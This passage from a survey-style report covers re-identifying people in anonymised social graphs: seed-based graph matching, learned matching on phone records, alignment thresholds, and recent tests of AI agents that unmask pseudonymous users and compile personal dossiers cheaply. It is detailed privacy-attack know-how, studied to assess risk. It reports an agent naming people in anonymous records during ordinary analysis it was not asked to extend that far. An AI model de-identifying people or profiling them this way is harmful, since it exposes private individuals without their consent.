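The same approach soon worked on a graph that somebody else had released. Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, ran a contest from November 2010 to January 2011 in which teams predicted missing ties in a social network. The organisers published a graph of 1,133,547 people and 7,237,983 ties, with random numbers in place of usernames. They held back some real ties and mixed them with an equal number of fake ones to make 8,960 test pairs. During the contest, someone revealed on its forum that the graph came from Flickr.

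Narayanan, Shi and Rubinstein (2011), in *Link Prediction by De-anonymization*, describe how they won a link prediction contest. They collected their own copy of much of Flickr, with 9.1 million users and 164 million ties. If they could identify both people in a test pair, they could look up in that copy whether the tie existed.

This time the seeds came from structure alone. The lists of the 20 most-followed users in the two copies had 18 people in common. The team measured how much the followers of each pair of these users overlapped in one copy, then looked for the same overlaps in the other. They found ten seeds by eye and later wrote a program to automate this step.

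The matches then spread much as before, but with simpler rules. A match needed at least four already matched contacts in common, a similarity of at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a similarity at least 0.2 higher than the next candidate's. The program ran for a few hours on an ordinary laptop and matched about 120,000 of the best-connected users. After the contest the organisers supplied nearly all the real identities, and 99.3% of these matches were right. A second round used looser rules and concentrated on the people in the test pairs. After it, 79.7% of those people had a match, and the best match was right for 97.8% of the people who had one. The team had a match for both people in 64.7% of the test pairs, and used ordinary prediction methods for much of the rest.

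Precision was far higher than in the Twitter experiment, mainly because the outside data was far better. Both copies of the network came from the same site, about six months apart. Where the two could be compared, 98% of the ties in the contest graph still existed in the team's copy. The team also concentrated on people with many ties, which give the algorithm more information for matching.

The contest did little harm to anyone's privacy, since the ties were already public on Flickr, but it is a useful warning for data holders. The organisers did not say where the graph came from when they released it, but once contestants knew, anyone with a laptop and a web crawler could collect almost perfect outside data. The second-placed team predicted the missing ties nearly as well as the winners without identifying anyone. It scored 0.969 and the winners scored 0.981, where the score is the chance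 of ranking a random real tie above a random fake one. Holding back a sensitive tie therefore gives little protection if an attacker can identify the people at both ends.

### Learning what a match looks like

In these attacks, researchers worked out by hand which clues to compare. If a data holder changes the data so that a clue no longer works, researchers have to find another. Sharad and Danezis (2014) set out to automate this work in *An Automated Social Graph De-anonymization Technique*.

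In 2012 the phone company Orange was preparing a research contest with call data from about 5 million customers in the Ivory Coast, and the organisers asked Sharad and Danezis to test the data's protection. One file contained the 2-neighbourhoods of about 8,300 customers. Each neighbourhood had its own random labels, so that nobody could join them into one large network. Sharad and Danezis saw that a direct contact of the central customer kept all their ties in the file, so this person could appear in two neighbourhoods with the same list of contacts' degrees. They cut up two public networks in the same way and compared these lists. They matched every such person who appeared in two neighbourhoods, and wrongly matched two different people at most 4 times in 10,000.

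The organisers responded by releasing fewer neighbourhoods and deleting the ties among people two steps from the centre. They also removed the direction, number and length of calls. These changes defeated the hand-made attack because the lists no longer matched.

The automated version sorts a person's contacts into ranges by degree and counts how many fall into each range. A *random forest*, a collection of 400 decision trees, compares the counts for two nodes and estimates whether they represent the same person. It learns from pairs that match and pairs that don't. The attacker can create these pairs by applying the same protection to any similar network, which doesn't have to include anybody in the released graph.

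Sharad and Danezis tested this on Epinions, a product review site, and Pokec, a Slovak social network. Both networks were already public, so the researchers knew which pairs matched. Under the stronger protection, the program recognised 36% of the true matches on Epinions and 21% on Pokec when set to wrongly accept 1% of the non-matching pairs. When it trained on one network and attacked the other, the figures fell only to 23% and 19%, so much of what it learned was about the protection method rather than a specific network.

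They also tested the program on two overlapping parts of Flickr, each with about 50,000 people. With ten seeds, it recognised 17% of true matches while accepting 1% of false ones. Using 1,250 seeds raised the 17% only to 24%, and there was no number of seeds below which the attack suddenly stopped working.

These percentages measure success at a much easier task than the 31% for Twitter does. The program judges one pair at a time, but an attacker looking for one person among 50,000 must consider 50,000 pairs. If the program accepted 1% of the wrong pairs, the attacker would have about 500 false candidates and a 17% chance that the right person was also on the list. The method could narrow a search or support other clues, but on its own it would rarely identify anyone in a large graph.

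### Recognising people by how they call

Eight years later, Creţu and colleagues had far more success with phone data, using a method that learns from people's habits as well as their ties. The method doesn't need outside data from the same period, because people tend to call similar contacts at similar times from month to month. A record from May can therefore identify somebody in a file from January.

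The researchers had 35 weeks of calls and texts for 43,606 subscribers of a mobile phone company. They treated the first 15 weeks as the released data and took the attacker's knowledge of each target from the other 20. They could check every attempted match because they knew which records in the two periods belonged to the same subscriber.

The attack first summarises each person's week as a set of numbers, such as how many people they called or texted, how long they usually went between interactions, and how many contacts made up 80% of their activity. An attacker who knows only the target's own interactions can compare only these numbers. An attacker who also knows the contacts' interactions can add them using a *graph neural network*, a program that updates each node's description using those of its neighbours. Here the network learns how much weight to give each contact, takes a weighted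 average of the contacts' numbers, and combines it with the person's own numbers. The output is a profile, a list of numbers that describes one person's week.

Training makes the profiles useful for identification. The program looks at three weekly records at a time, two from the same person and one from somebody else. Its error on each trio, the *triplet loss*, is

loss = max(0, d(same) − d(different) + λ).

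d(same) is the distance between the same person's two profiles, d(different) is the distance from one of those profiles to the other person's, and λ is a safety margin. Suppose the margin is 0.5, the same person's profiles are 0.4 apart, and the other person's is 0.7 away. The loss is 0.4 − 0.7 + 0.5, or 0.2, so training adjusts the program to move the matching profiles closer together and the other one further away. The loss reaches zero once the other person's profile is at least 0.5 further away than the match. The attacker can train the program this way with the released data alone, as long as the file shows which weekly records belong to the same person.

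To identify a target, the attacker computes a profile from one week of outside data and finds the nearest profile in the released data. The table shows how often this worked when the outside data came from the week after the released data ended. The last column gives the best result when the attacker had several weeks of outside data.

| What the attacker knows | Nearest profile is right | Right person in nearest 10 | Right person in nearest 100 | Nearest is right, several weeks |
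|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions with direct contacts | 14.7% | 34.7% | 61.9% | 19.4% |
| Interactions up to two steps away | 52.4% | 77.2% | 92.4% | 66.0% |
| Interactions up to three steps away | 56.7% | 81.7% | 94.6% | 69.3% |

A random guess would be right once in 43,606 tries. The attack always returns a guess and every target is in the file, so precision and recall are the same. An attacker with two steps of data would pick the wrong person almost half the time on the first guess, but could be fairly sure that a list of 100 candidates included the right one.

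The attack's accuracy fell slowly over time. When the outside data came from 20 weeks after the released data, it still identified 24.3% of people from their network out to two steps and 5.8% from their direct contacts alone. Accuracy dipped in weeks with a national holiday, which suggests that the attack relies on people's normal routines. Some people were much easier to identify than others. All else being equal, those who called and texted more, and who divided their activity more evenly among their contacts, were easier to identify. Call length made no clear difference. Even so, the two-step attack identified 87% of subscribers in at least one of the 20 weeks.

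It is hard to say how much of this success came from structure. In the direct-contact attack, Creţu and colleagues left out ties among the target's contacts. Without the timing and type of interactions, that attacker would know only the number of contacts, which rarely singles anyone out, so nearly all of the 14.7% must come from behaviour. For the two-step attack, the researchers rebuilt Sharad and Danezis's method, which uses only degrees, and ran it on the same phone data. It identified 0.3% of people, and 8.3% when they added the behavioural numbers. That is still far below 52.4%, so the way the neural network combines the information also matters a great deal. The 52.4% figure is not a suitable estimate of the risk when a data holder releases only ties, without times.

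The outside data would also be difficult for most people to get. One week of the target's own calls might come from their phone, but the two-step attack also needs the records of all their contacts. A phone company has those records, and an intelligence agency may. Creţu and colleagues note that American agencies could once obtain records up to three steps from a suspect, until a 2015 law reduced this to two. Their attack also threatens a common way of storing data, in which a company might give its customers new random labels every month so that nobody can follow a person from one file to the next. Someone with two of these files could link many of the customers without knowing any names. If they then learned one customer's name, they would have a much longer history of that person.

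The researchers repeated the test with Bluetooth data from 587 university students over four weeks. The records contained the time and signal strength of each contact, and signal strength gives a rough idea of distance. Using only direct contacts, the attack identified 26.4% of the students on the first guess and ranked the right person among the ten closest matches for 60.1%. The score is higher than for phone calls, but the attacker had to choose among 587 people rather than 43,606. The result matters for contact-tracing apps that rely on changing each phone's label often, because a person's meetings may still reveal who they are.

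### Structural matching in 2025 and 2026

The argument that removing names has repeatedly failed to protect networks still rests largely on the early attacks. *Differentially Private Modeling of Disease Transmission within Human Contact Networks* (2026), for example, cites the 2007 and 2009 papers to support it. Much of the newer work on structure improves and compares matching methods, often for purposes other than attack, such as helping an online shop recognise a customer on two sites or a bank find the same fraudster in two sets of transactions.

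In *PLANETALIGN*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 14 matching methods and 18 datasets into a free software library. Most of the methods still start from seeds, which this field calls *anchor* pairs. Older methods assume that people who match should have contacts who match. Later ones turn each node into a list of numbers and compare the lists, as Creţu and colleagues do. The newest treat matching as moving one network onto the other with the least total effort, an approach known as *optimal transport*. Yu and colleagues report that recent optimal transport methods consistently perform best.

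These results don't show that the methods would beat the 2009 attack by a similar amount on a real release. The library's main measure is the share of people whose true match is among a method's top few candidates. A method gains nothing on this measure by leaving someone unmatched when the match is doubtful, although an attacker who wants few mistakes would care about that. Seven of the datasets are also artificial. Yu and colleagues made them by taking a single network, adding 10% false ties and deleting 15% of the real ones, so the networks to be matched have far more in common than Flickr and Twitter had. The other 11 are real, including one that pairs Twitter with the location-sharing site Foursquare. Attacks clearly take less effort now, because anyone can download several tested algorithms and run them with a few lines of code, whereas Narayanan and Shmatikov had to invent theirs.

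Structural matching still works less well when a network's ties change. *Matching and mixing* (2026) tests this by randomly altering a network's ties, step by step, and counting how many people an algorithm can still match with the original. Its tests include a Facebook friendship network and emails from a large European research institution. *Invisible Trails?* (2026) rates structural matching as accurate, but slow on large networks and sensitive to changes in them.

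The attack in *Invisible Trails?* uses online behaviour instead, but as with planted accounts, the attacker can help create a distinctive pattern without waiting for one to appear. On a website with 10,655 users, passive observation narrowed the candidates to ten usernames. The researchers then steered two users towards a topic so that each would post two messages. This improved their measure of success fivefold, which is equivalent to cutting the ten candidates to about two.

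Names are easier to match than structure when both networks have them. *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025) compared names and handles to find academics from Twitter among 16.7 million users of Bluesky, a similar site. On a sample of 1,500 Twitter profiles that people had also searched for by hand, the matching program scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. An attacker can't use names to identify nodes in a released graph that has none, but can use them to combine friend lists from several sites into fuller outside data and to find seeds, as in the Twitter experiment.

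*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) tests whether AI agents can link anonymous records to real people without the expert knowledge and custom methods that earlier attacks needed.

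## What can AI agents add to such an attack?

In 2008, a year before their attack on Twitter, Narayanan and Shmatikov showed that a handful of film ratings could identify people in a dataset that Netflix had released without names. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* tested AI agents on the same task. The researchers drew 1,000 users at random from the Netflix data and took between two and eight ratings from each user's history as the attacker's outside data. To make this data unreliable, they changed about half the ratings by one star and moved the dates by up to three weeks. The agents could open files and run code but couldn't search the web. They were told only in general terms to compare films, ratings and dates.

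| Ratings the attacker knows | 2008 method, two settings | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.0% and 60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 90.5% and 91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7% and 97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 98.3% and 98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

GPT-5's advantage is large only when the attacker knows two ratings, and in that case Claude 4.5 did slightly worse than the older method. Claude often left several plausible candidates unresolved, while GPT-5 used weak clues to choose between them. The table counts only correct matches, so it doesn't show how often GPT-5 chose the wrong person. The older method gives no answer when the best candidate is barely ahead of the next, so some of GPT-5's advantage may come from guessing more often. Still, both agents worked out a comparison that once needed a specialist to design and tune.

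The same researchers tried a harder task with no list of candidates. They gave an agent that could search the web 40 search histories from a file that the internet company AOL released in 2006. The agent named 10 people whose identities the researchers could confirm. The researchers had picked histories in which the same places, jobs or interests kept coming up, so most AOL users would probably be harder to identify.

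Agents can also identify people when nobody asks them to. In 20 constructed cases where Claude 4.5 was instructed only to do an ordinary analysis, it linked an anonymous record to the right person in 16. An honest researcher who gives a released file to an agent could therefore end up with names in the results.

### From posts to names

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could identify people from their online posts. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each person's posts, removing direct identifiers such as usernames and personal web addresses but keeping workplaces, interests and the names of people the user was connected to. An agent then searched the web for the person behind each summary.

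The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for the rest, for a precision of 90% and a recall of 67%. Each person cost $1 to $4. Lermen and colleagues warn that these profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, since people who link to their LinkedIn page are probably not trying to hide. In two smaller tests on Reddit users, recall was between 25% and 52%, and precision between 72% and 90%.

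The researchers also tested the agent on interviews with scientists that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had published with some identifying details removed. The agent proposed names for 11 of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The researchers judged nine of these names correct but had no list of true identities to check them against.

A separate experiment replaced the agent with a fixed sequence of steps, which showed what each step contributed. A language model summarised each Hacker News account, and a search program found the LinkedIn profiles with the most similar summaries. A model then reasoned about this shortlist, and a confidence score let the attacker discard doubtful matches. The pool contained 89,000 users, according to iTnews' *AI can unmask online users for just a few dollars each*. With the score cutoff set so that 99% of matches were right,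 an adapted version of the 2008 Netflix method found 0.1% of people. The search step alone found 4.4%, and adding the reasoning step raised this to 45.1%.

Everyone in this test had a matching profile in the pool, which a real attacker can't count on. Lermen and colleagues expect an attacker to identify a smaller share of ordinary users, but argue that a careful attacker would make no more wrong guesses about them. Even if they are right, each match would be less trustworthy. At the test's rates, 1,000 targets would produce about 451 right matches and 5 wrong ones. If only 100 of those targets were in the pool and the number of wrong matches stayed the same, the attacker would get about 45 right and 5 wrong, and precision would fall from about 99% to 90%.

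### From a home address to a name

Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, gave agents location data but no text. Forty-three volunteers in Switzerland supplied their home addresses and, if they had one, a work address. The researchers simulated three weeks of phone locations around these addresses and added invented leisure stops as noise. For each volunteer, the agents estimated where the phone was at night and during the working day, found the addresses, and checked an official register to see how many homes the building contained. They then looked for residents in public directories and tried to confirm the best candidate using other sources, such as an employer's website. The agents stopped if the evidence was too weak at any stage.

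The agents named 19 people and were right about 18 of them, at an average of $2.24 and 17 minutes per attempt. The researchers had searched by hand and judged that only 25 of the 43 people could be identified from public information, and the agents correctly identified 72% of them. People in a public residential register were easier to identify, so the results depend partly on what a country publishes.

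Thees and colleagues compare this with a 2007 study that named about 5% of 172 drivers from two weeks of location data. The comparison suggests how much has changed, but it doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because the 2007 study used real journeys and a single phone directory. Thees and colleagues also didn't measure how long a person would have taken.

### How much does web search contribute?

A language model may recognise somebody from its training data without looking anything up. In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 artificial interviews about real people who had answered questions publicly on Reddit, said who they were, and linked to pages about themselves. The interviews left out their names but kept details of their work and lives. Wen and Li tested 15 combinations of models and settings, including four models both with and without search, to separate the effect of search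 from recognition.

Search improved precision and recall for all four models. Without it, three models that anyone can download identified between 15% and 28% of the people. The five best combinations, all with search, identified 47% to 48%. Models also gave confident answers more often with search. Kimi K3, one of the downloadable models, did so for about 39% of interviews when it had search and 12% when it didn't. More than 90% of its confident answers were right in both cases.

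Once the right person appeared in the search results, the models identified them more than 88% of the time, so the main difficulty was finding the right page. Real interviews were much harder to match, or at least harder to confirm. Wen and Li tried all 1,250 interviews Anthropic had published and could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. The people in the artificial interviews were unusually easy to find online, and some correct matches in the real ones may have been impossible to verify.

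### An investigation for $16

An attacker with a released graph also needs to work in the opposite direction, starting with a name and finding out about the person. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, built an agent that does this using sources anyone can query online. They argue that the effort of an investigation has always protected privacy online, because the average person was never worth it.

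In a test to measure the cost, three professional investigators and the agent tried to answer 88 questions about the families, relationships, homes and lives of seven volunteers. *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the investigators answered 55% of the questions correctly, taking about four hours and costing $284 per volunteer on average. The agent reached the same score for $16, about one eighteenth of the cost, and 78% for $70. The investigators could use paid databases and AI tools, but couldn't visit places or interview anyone, as they might in normal work. Because the test had only seven volunteers, the exact cost ratio could easily be different in a larger one.

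The agent also wrote full dossiers on about 140 volunteers at roughly $100 each. The 89 who reviewed theirs rated them 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy on average. Their median guess was that a person would need 30 hours to do the same work, which would cost about $2,160 at the investigators' average rate of $72 an hour.

Nearly all the volunteers found at least one mistake. In a closer check of 20 dossiers, about 3% of the claims were false and another 2% could not be settled. The volunteers' reviews suggest that some mistakes could do real damage, and 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026) reports that 13% of the false claims assessed could cause serious harm.

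Some of the most surprising findings were about relationships between people. One volunteer didn't expect the agent to connect them to their father, because neither had ever written about the relationship publicly. In another case, the agent worked out that two of a volunteer's romantic relationships had overlapped. But it also misidentified a family cat's Facebook page as the profile of a volunteer's sister.

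### Nobody has published a test on a social graph

These studies used text, ratings, locations and web pages. Apparently no one has yet published a test of an agent re-identifying people in a released social graph. Wen and Li's October 2026 summary of earlier language-model attacks doesn't mention one.

The results don't carry over directly, because an agent can search for the words in an interview but not for a pattern of ties. Node 8302 has four contacts who fall into two pairs, and no search engine accepts that as a query. The agent would first have to collect names and ties from elsewhere, then match them to the released graph using the structural methods that researchers have been developing since 2009. An agent could help by supplying an outside graph, seeds and working code, and by checking the candidate matches.

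A fair test would need a graph of consenting people whose identities the researchers knew. It would also need a standard matching program working from the same outside data, to show how much the agent added. Because models can sometimes identify people from their training data, it would help to use a graph that had never been online and to run the agent with and without web search.

### Building a partial outside graph

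The dossiers are the best evidence that an agent could collect ties. Investigations ordinarily cover family, partners and colleagues, and the agent found some ties that the volunteers thought nobody could discover. Commercial tools are starting to do this too. Lacsina's *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* describes an experimental tool from the facial recognition company Clearview that looks for a person's possible associates, employers and social accounts. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) reviews systems that gather public information and save what they extract in a searchable graph. An agent that can link accounts on different sites, as in the Hacker News test, could also combine a person's contacts from several sites.

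None of this shows how complete such a graph would be. Paleka and colleagues measured whether the agent could answer chosen questions about a person, not whether it could find all of the person's contacts and the ties among them. Completeness matters a great deal if the attacker needs an exact match. If an agent finds each real tie 80% of the time and never invents one, it has about a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of finding all six ties in Nadia's ego network. For someone with ten contacts and 15 ties among them, or 25 ties in total, the chance is about 0.4% (0.8²⁵). These figures assume that the agent misses ties independently, but even a good agent would rarely reconstruct a large ego network exactly.

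Matching methods that spread out from seeds tolerate many missing ties, so a graph with gaps could still be useful to them.

False ties are harder to assess. A group of 1,000 people with ten contacts each has 5,000 ties and 494,500 unconnected pairs. If an agent checked every pair and wrongly reported a tie for 1% of the unconnected ones, it would add about 4,900 false ties, nearly as many as the real ones. An agent that reports a tie only when it finds evidence should do far better. If its ties were as reliable as the claims in the dossiers, only about 150 of every 5,000 would be false. Yu and colleagues added more noise than that to their artificial test networks, where the false ties equalled 10% of the real ones.

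However, the errors in those test networks are random, while errors from the web would often come in groups. If the agent treats two women called Nadia in the same city as one person, one node gets two sets of friends, and the resulting pattern may match nobody or the wrong Nadia. Treating one person's two accounts as two people splits her contacts between two nodes. The cat on Facebook would become an extra relative, perhaps with ties to the whole family. Each error also changes the neighbourhoods of everyone connected to the node, and a matching program may use one wrong match as evidence for the next.

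Agents can catch some false ties. 爱范儿 describes a trial in which the researchers planted false details about one volunteer online, including an invented girlfriend thanked in a research paper. The agent noted in its dossier that somebody was deliberately obscuring the facts, and it used only about 5% of its budget to investigate the girlfriend. This result is encouraging for an attacker, but it comes from one volunteer, and nobody has measured how many false ties would remain in a graph of thousands of people.

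The ties an agent finds also have to match the kind in the released data. Relatives and colleagues found online may correspond well to a network built from government registers, but less well to a record of who texts whom. Cost matters too. At $100 a person, full dossiers on 1,000 people would cost $100,000, while dossiers on Nadia and the 50 people closest to her would cost $5,100. An attacker who needed only the ties could probably pay much less. An ordinary web crawler can collect public friend lists for very little, so an agent is most useful for ties scattered across many sites.

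### Finding seeds

If a released graph includes posts, locations or other detailed records about some of its members, the 2026 results apply fairly directly to those people. An agent could identify them from the records, and their nodes would then serve as seeds for a structural attack on everyone else. The others would be at risk even if only a few people revealed much about themselves.

Agents could identify seeds cheaply. Thees and colleagues spent about $96 on 43 attempts and got 18 correct names, a little over $5 per name. The Hacker News test cost about $1.50 to $6 per correct name. Narayanan and Shmatikov needed at most about 45 seeds for their matches to spread. At these prices, that many seeds would cost less than $300 if the released graph contained clues of similar quality.

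An attacker looking for seeds can also be selective, because a few dozen correct identifications are enough, even if most people are missed. Wen and Li found that a model's stated confidence often indicates which of its answers are right. For the six strongest combinations with search, keeping only the confident answers raised precision from between 18% and 45% to between 89% and 97%. Among 45 seeds, that would leave between one and five mistakes. Filtering doesn't work equally well for every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right only 44% of the time when it rated its confidence as high, compared with 97% when it chose very high.

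Nobody has tested how many wrong seeds an attack can include and still succeed when an agent also builds the outside graph. Errors in the seeds and the graph could reinforce each other. An agent that has confused two people in the outside graph might choose the wrong node as a seed for the same reason, and the false ties would then appear to confirm that choice.

There is much less evidence that an agent would help when the graph contains only ties. The text and location studies don't cover finding seeds in such a graph, so the agent would have to find them as earlier attackers did, for example among the most-followed users. It might well manage this, but no published experiment has shown it.

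### Writing and running the matching code

The safest inference is probably that agents could write the code for such an attack. In the Netflix test, agents given general instructions worked with a data file, compared noisy records and chose a match. Newer models have since replaced both models in that test. An agent attacking a social graph wouldn't need to invent a method, because it could use Yu and colleagues' free library.

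For the same reason, writing code may be the least important thing an agent adds. An attacker with some programming experience can already use the library. An agent would mainly help people without that experience, and would save experienced attackers the work of converting data from many sources into one format.

An agent's judgement in such an attack remains untested. The Netflix test had only 1,000 candidates, each had exactly one right answer, and a mistake about one user had no effect on the next. In a large social graph, early mistakes can spread, some people are missing altogether, and the agent has to decide how strict to be without knowing which matches are right. Claude 4.5's results also varied widely from one sample of users to another when it had only two ratings to work with. An attacker who ran an agent once on a real graph might have little idea whether the attack had worked.

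### Checking each candidate

Structural matching often produces a shortlist. In Creţu and colleagues' two-step attack on phone records, an agent that always chose correctly from the ten nearest profiles would raise the success rate from 52% to 77%.

There is good evidence that agents can make this sort of choice when they have suitable facts. In the LinkedIn experiment, reasoning about a shortlist raised recall tenfold at the same precision. The location agents stopped without naming anybody in 14 of the 16 cases where the researchers had judged that neither the person nor the household could be identified. But in two other cases their caution led them to reject the right name after finding it, partly because they couldn't confirm the person's workplace or because the address seemed to be in a building with several homes.

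An agent can check candidates only against a fact that appears both in the released file and somewhere the agent can find it. Suppose there are ten candidates for Nadia, and the file gives each person's occupation. If 1 in 20 people share hers, the chance that none of the nine wrong candidates do is about 63% (0.95⁹), and the check would then leave only her. But if the agent has found one of her old jobs instead, the check will probably eliminate Nadia and may leave someone else. If the file contains only ties, the agent can check a candidate only against more ties, which it would have to find first.

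The fact must also come from a separate source. If an agent built its outside graph from a page that confuses two people, rechecking that page will seem to confirm the mistake. Thees and colleagues reduced a similar risk by settling the address before the search for a name began, so that a promising candidate couldn't change the agents' view of where the person lived.

Agents can also explain away evidence against a match. When Wen and Li replaced identifying details in their interviews with plausible false ones, average accuracy fell by half, but several models dismissed the contradictions as transcription errors and named the right person anyway. Those models were right to ignore the contradictions because the details had been altered, but with a real shortlist, a contradiction may mean that the candidate is the wrong person.

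## Can a uniqueness score cap what an agent could infer?

When a release contains only ties and random labels, no agent can tell two people apart if swapping them would leave every tie unchanged. In the seven-person graph, A and B know each other, both know C, and neither knows anyone else. Suppose A and B get the labels 41 and 57 in such a release. Node 41 could be A and node 57 could be B, or the reverse. The ties among the real people are the same either way, so no fact about those people can show which is right. Even an agent that had read A's diary and every web page about B would have only a 50% chance of choosing A's node.

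This is a true cap on identity disclosure, but it comes from the symmetry of the whole graph, which the usual uniqueness scores don't measure. Those scores are often much lower than the cap.

### People with a double

An *automorphism* is a rearrangement of the nodes that keeps every tie in place. Two nodes are *automorphic* if an automorphism can move one to the other's position. De Jong and colleagues prove that twins are always automorphic, but people who aren't twins can be automorphic too. Suppose P knows Q, Q knows R and R knows S. P and S have different contacts, so they aren't twins. But reversing the chain swaps P with S and Q with R while keeping every tie in place, so P and S are automorphic.

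The twins A and B are better protected than P and S. If somebody leaks Q's node number, the attacker can tell P from S, because only P knows Q. But the attacker couldn't tell A from B even with the node numbers of everyone else in the graph.

To turn this into a figure, sort people into groups whose members are all automorphic to one another, and count anyone without a double as a group of one. In a group of k people, each guess has a 1 in k chance of being right, so an attacker can expect at most one correct identification per group. From ties alone, then, the largest share of people that any attacker can expect to identify is

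number of groups ÷ number of people.

For the seven-person graph this is 6/7, or 86%. Hay and colleagues describe a quick way to find the groups. The method sorts people by how many contacts they have, then splits each group according to which groups its members' contacts belong to, and repeats the splitting until no group changes. In almost all graphs, the final groups are the automorphic ones.

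Few people in a typical friendship network have a double. Counting twins gives the minimum number of people who do, and de Jong and colleagues found that twins make up 76% of a network of co-authors and 53% of the email network of the energy company Enron, but only 0.2% of the University of Illinois Facebook network. In the adolescent health survey, a third of the participants have a unique ego network, but about 98% are unique at two steps, so the cap for that network is at least 98%.

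Random graphs have even less symmetry. Cullina and Kiyavash (2017), in *Exact alignment recovery for correlated Erdős-Rényi graphs*, recall an older result that a large random graph usually has no doubles once its average degree exceeds ln n, the natural logarithm of the number of people (9.2 for 10,000 people).

To promise more than this, a data holder has to assume that the attacker does not know part of the network's structure. The ego-network score assumes that the attacker knows only one person's immediate surroundings in the network.

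### Matching two whole networks

An attacker with a named copy of the network can use everyone's connections at once. In *On the Privacy of Anonymized Networks*, Pedarsani and Grossglauser (2011) imagined a university that releases its email records without names. The attacker builds an incomplete network of the same people from the public web pages of departments and research groups, a task an agent might do well. Pedarsani and Grossglauser asked when the attacker could match everyone from structure alone, without any seeds.

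The model starts with a hidden network of n people in which any two have a tie with probability p. The released graph and the outside data are imperfect copies of this network. Each copy keeps each tie with probability s, independently of the other ties and of the other copy. The attacker considers every way of pairing the people in the outside data with the nodes in the released graph, and chooses the one that leaves the fewest ties in either copy without a counterpart in the other.

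In a hidden network of 10,000 people with an average of 20 ties each, p is about 0.002. If each copy keeps 80% of the ties, a tie appears in both with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, so the average person has 12.8 ties in common between the copies. If the attacker matches everyone correctly except for two people who are swapped, the swap destroys about 26 agreements, nearly all of the two people's common ties, and almost never creates a new one. Counting agreements therefore easily distinguishes the correct pairing from the swapped one, even if both people have ordinary ego networks.

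Ruling out a single swap is not enough, because the correct pairing has to beat every possible wrong one. Pedarsani and Grossglauser proved that it does so in large sparse networks if

nps³ ÷ (2 − s) > 8 ln n.

The worked case falls far short of this condition, with a left side of 8.5 and a right side of 73.7. Even two perfect copies would not meet it. But the condition is only sufficient, so matching may succeed without it, and the researchers said that several steps in their proof were loose.

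Cullina and Kiyavash found the actual threshold. In sparse networks, exact matching is possible if the average number of common ties is greater than ln n, and impossible if it is smaller:

nps² > ln n.

At s = 0.8 the left side is 12.8, which is above 9.2, but at s = 0.6 it is 7.2, which is too low. The threshold for this network is about s = 0.68.

The theorem has further conditions. Write p₁₁ for the probability that a pair of people has a tie in both copies, p₁₀ and p₀₁ for a tie in only one of them, and p₀₀ for a tie in neither. The first three must be small, and p₁₀p₀₁ ÷ (p₁₁p₀₀) must be no larger than the order of 1/(ln n)³. At s = 0.8 that ratio is about 0.00008, against a benchmark of 0.0013. Wu, Xu and Yu (2021), in *Settling the Sharp Reconstruction Thresholds of Random Graph Matching*, later gave a version that also covers dense networks:

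n(√(p₁₁p₀₀) − √(p₁₀p₀₁))² > ln n.

This lowers the two figures only slightly, to 12.5 and 6.9, so the answers stay the same. All these theorems describe networks that grow without limit, so for 10,000 people they are good approximations rather than guarantees.

An ego-network test on the released copy would not have revealed the danger. People in that copy have 16 contacts on average, and any two people know each other with a probability of 0.16%. About 18% of people have any ties among their contacts, and about 2% have two or more. With so few ties among contacts, almost nobody is unique, but an attacker with the second copy could in principle identify all 10,000 people.

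The two copies don't have to be equally good. A data holder often releases every tie on record, so only the outside data has gaps. If the outside copy keeps a share b of the ties, the average number of common ties is 20b, and exact matching becomes possible once b passes 46%. A few false ties make little difference. An agent that found half of the ties and added one false tie for every ten real ones would still be above the threshold. But it would have to do this for the whole population, with its errors scattered at random.

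### Does looking further out fix the score?

A two-step test would have revealed the risk to the data holder in this case, since almost everyone in a random network this dense is unique at two steps. But no fixed distance is enough for every network.

Hay and colleagues prove that if a random graph grows while its average degree stays the same, patterns at any fixed distance start to repeat, and the groups of matching people grow in proportion to the graph. The share of people who are unique therefore shrinks towards zero, whether the test covers two steps or ten. But Massoulié (2025), in *Computational thresholds in high-dimensional statistics*, reports that whole-graph matching can still identify a fixed share of the people in such a graph if they have more than one common tie on average. The method he describes succeeds where a fixed-distance test fails partly because it uses ties further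 out as the graph grows.

The contrast is mainly theoretical, because the patterns repeat only in very large graphs. Hay and colleagues still found some unique people in simulated graphs of fewer than a million nodes. But the contrast means that a score near zero doesn't prove that whole-graph matching will fail, whatever distance the data holder chose.

### Missing the threshold by a little

The network with s = 0.6 falls below the threshold for exact matching, which means identifying all 10,000 people correctly. Exact matching fails mainly because some people have no ties in common between the copies, so the attacker has nothing to match them with. The expected number of such people is about n × e^(−nps²), which here is seven. An attacker could therefore fail at exact matching and still identify almost everyone.

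*Partial Recovery of Erdős-Rényi Graph Alignment via k-Core Alignment* (Cullina, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2018) shows that the share of people an attacker can match approaches 100% as the average number of common ties grows, however slowly. Massoulié puts the threshold for identifying some fixed share at an average of one common tie per person. At that point the common ties start to join a large part of the population into a single connected network.

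The table applies these results to the worked case. The last column, on fast algorithms, anticipates the results described below.

| Ties each copy keeps | Common ties per person | People with no common tie | Possible in principle | Possible with a fast algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.8 | probably none | everyone | everyone |
| 60% | 7.2 | about 7 | nearly everyone | nearly everyone |
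| 50% | 5.0 | about 67 | at least a fixed share | probably nobody, without seeds |
| 20% | 0.8 | about 4,500 | no fixed share | no fixed share |

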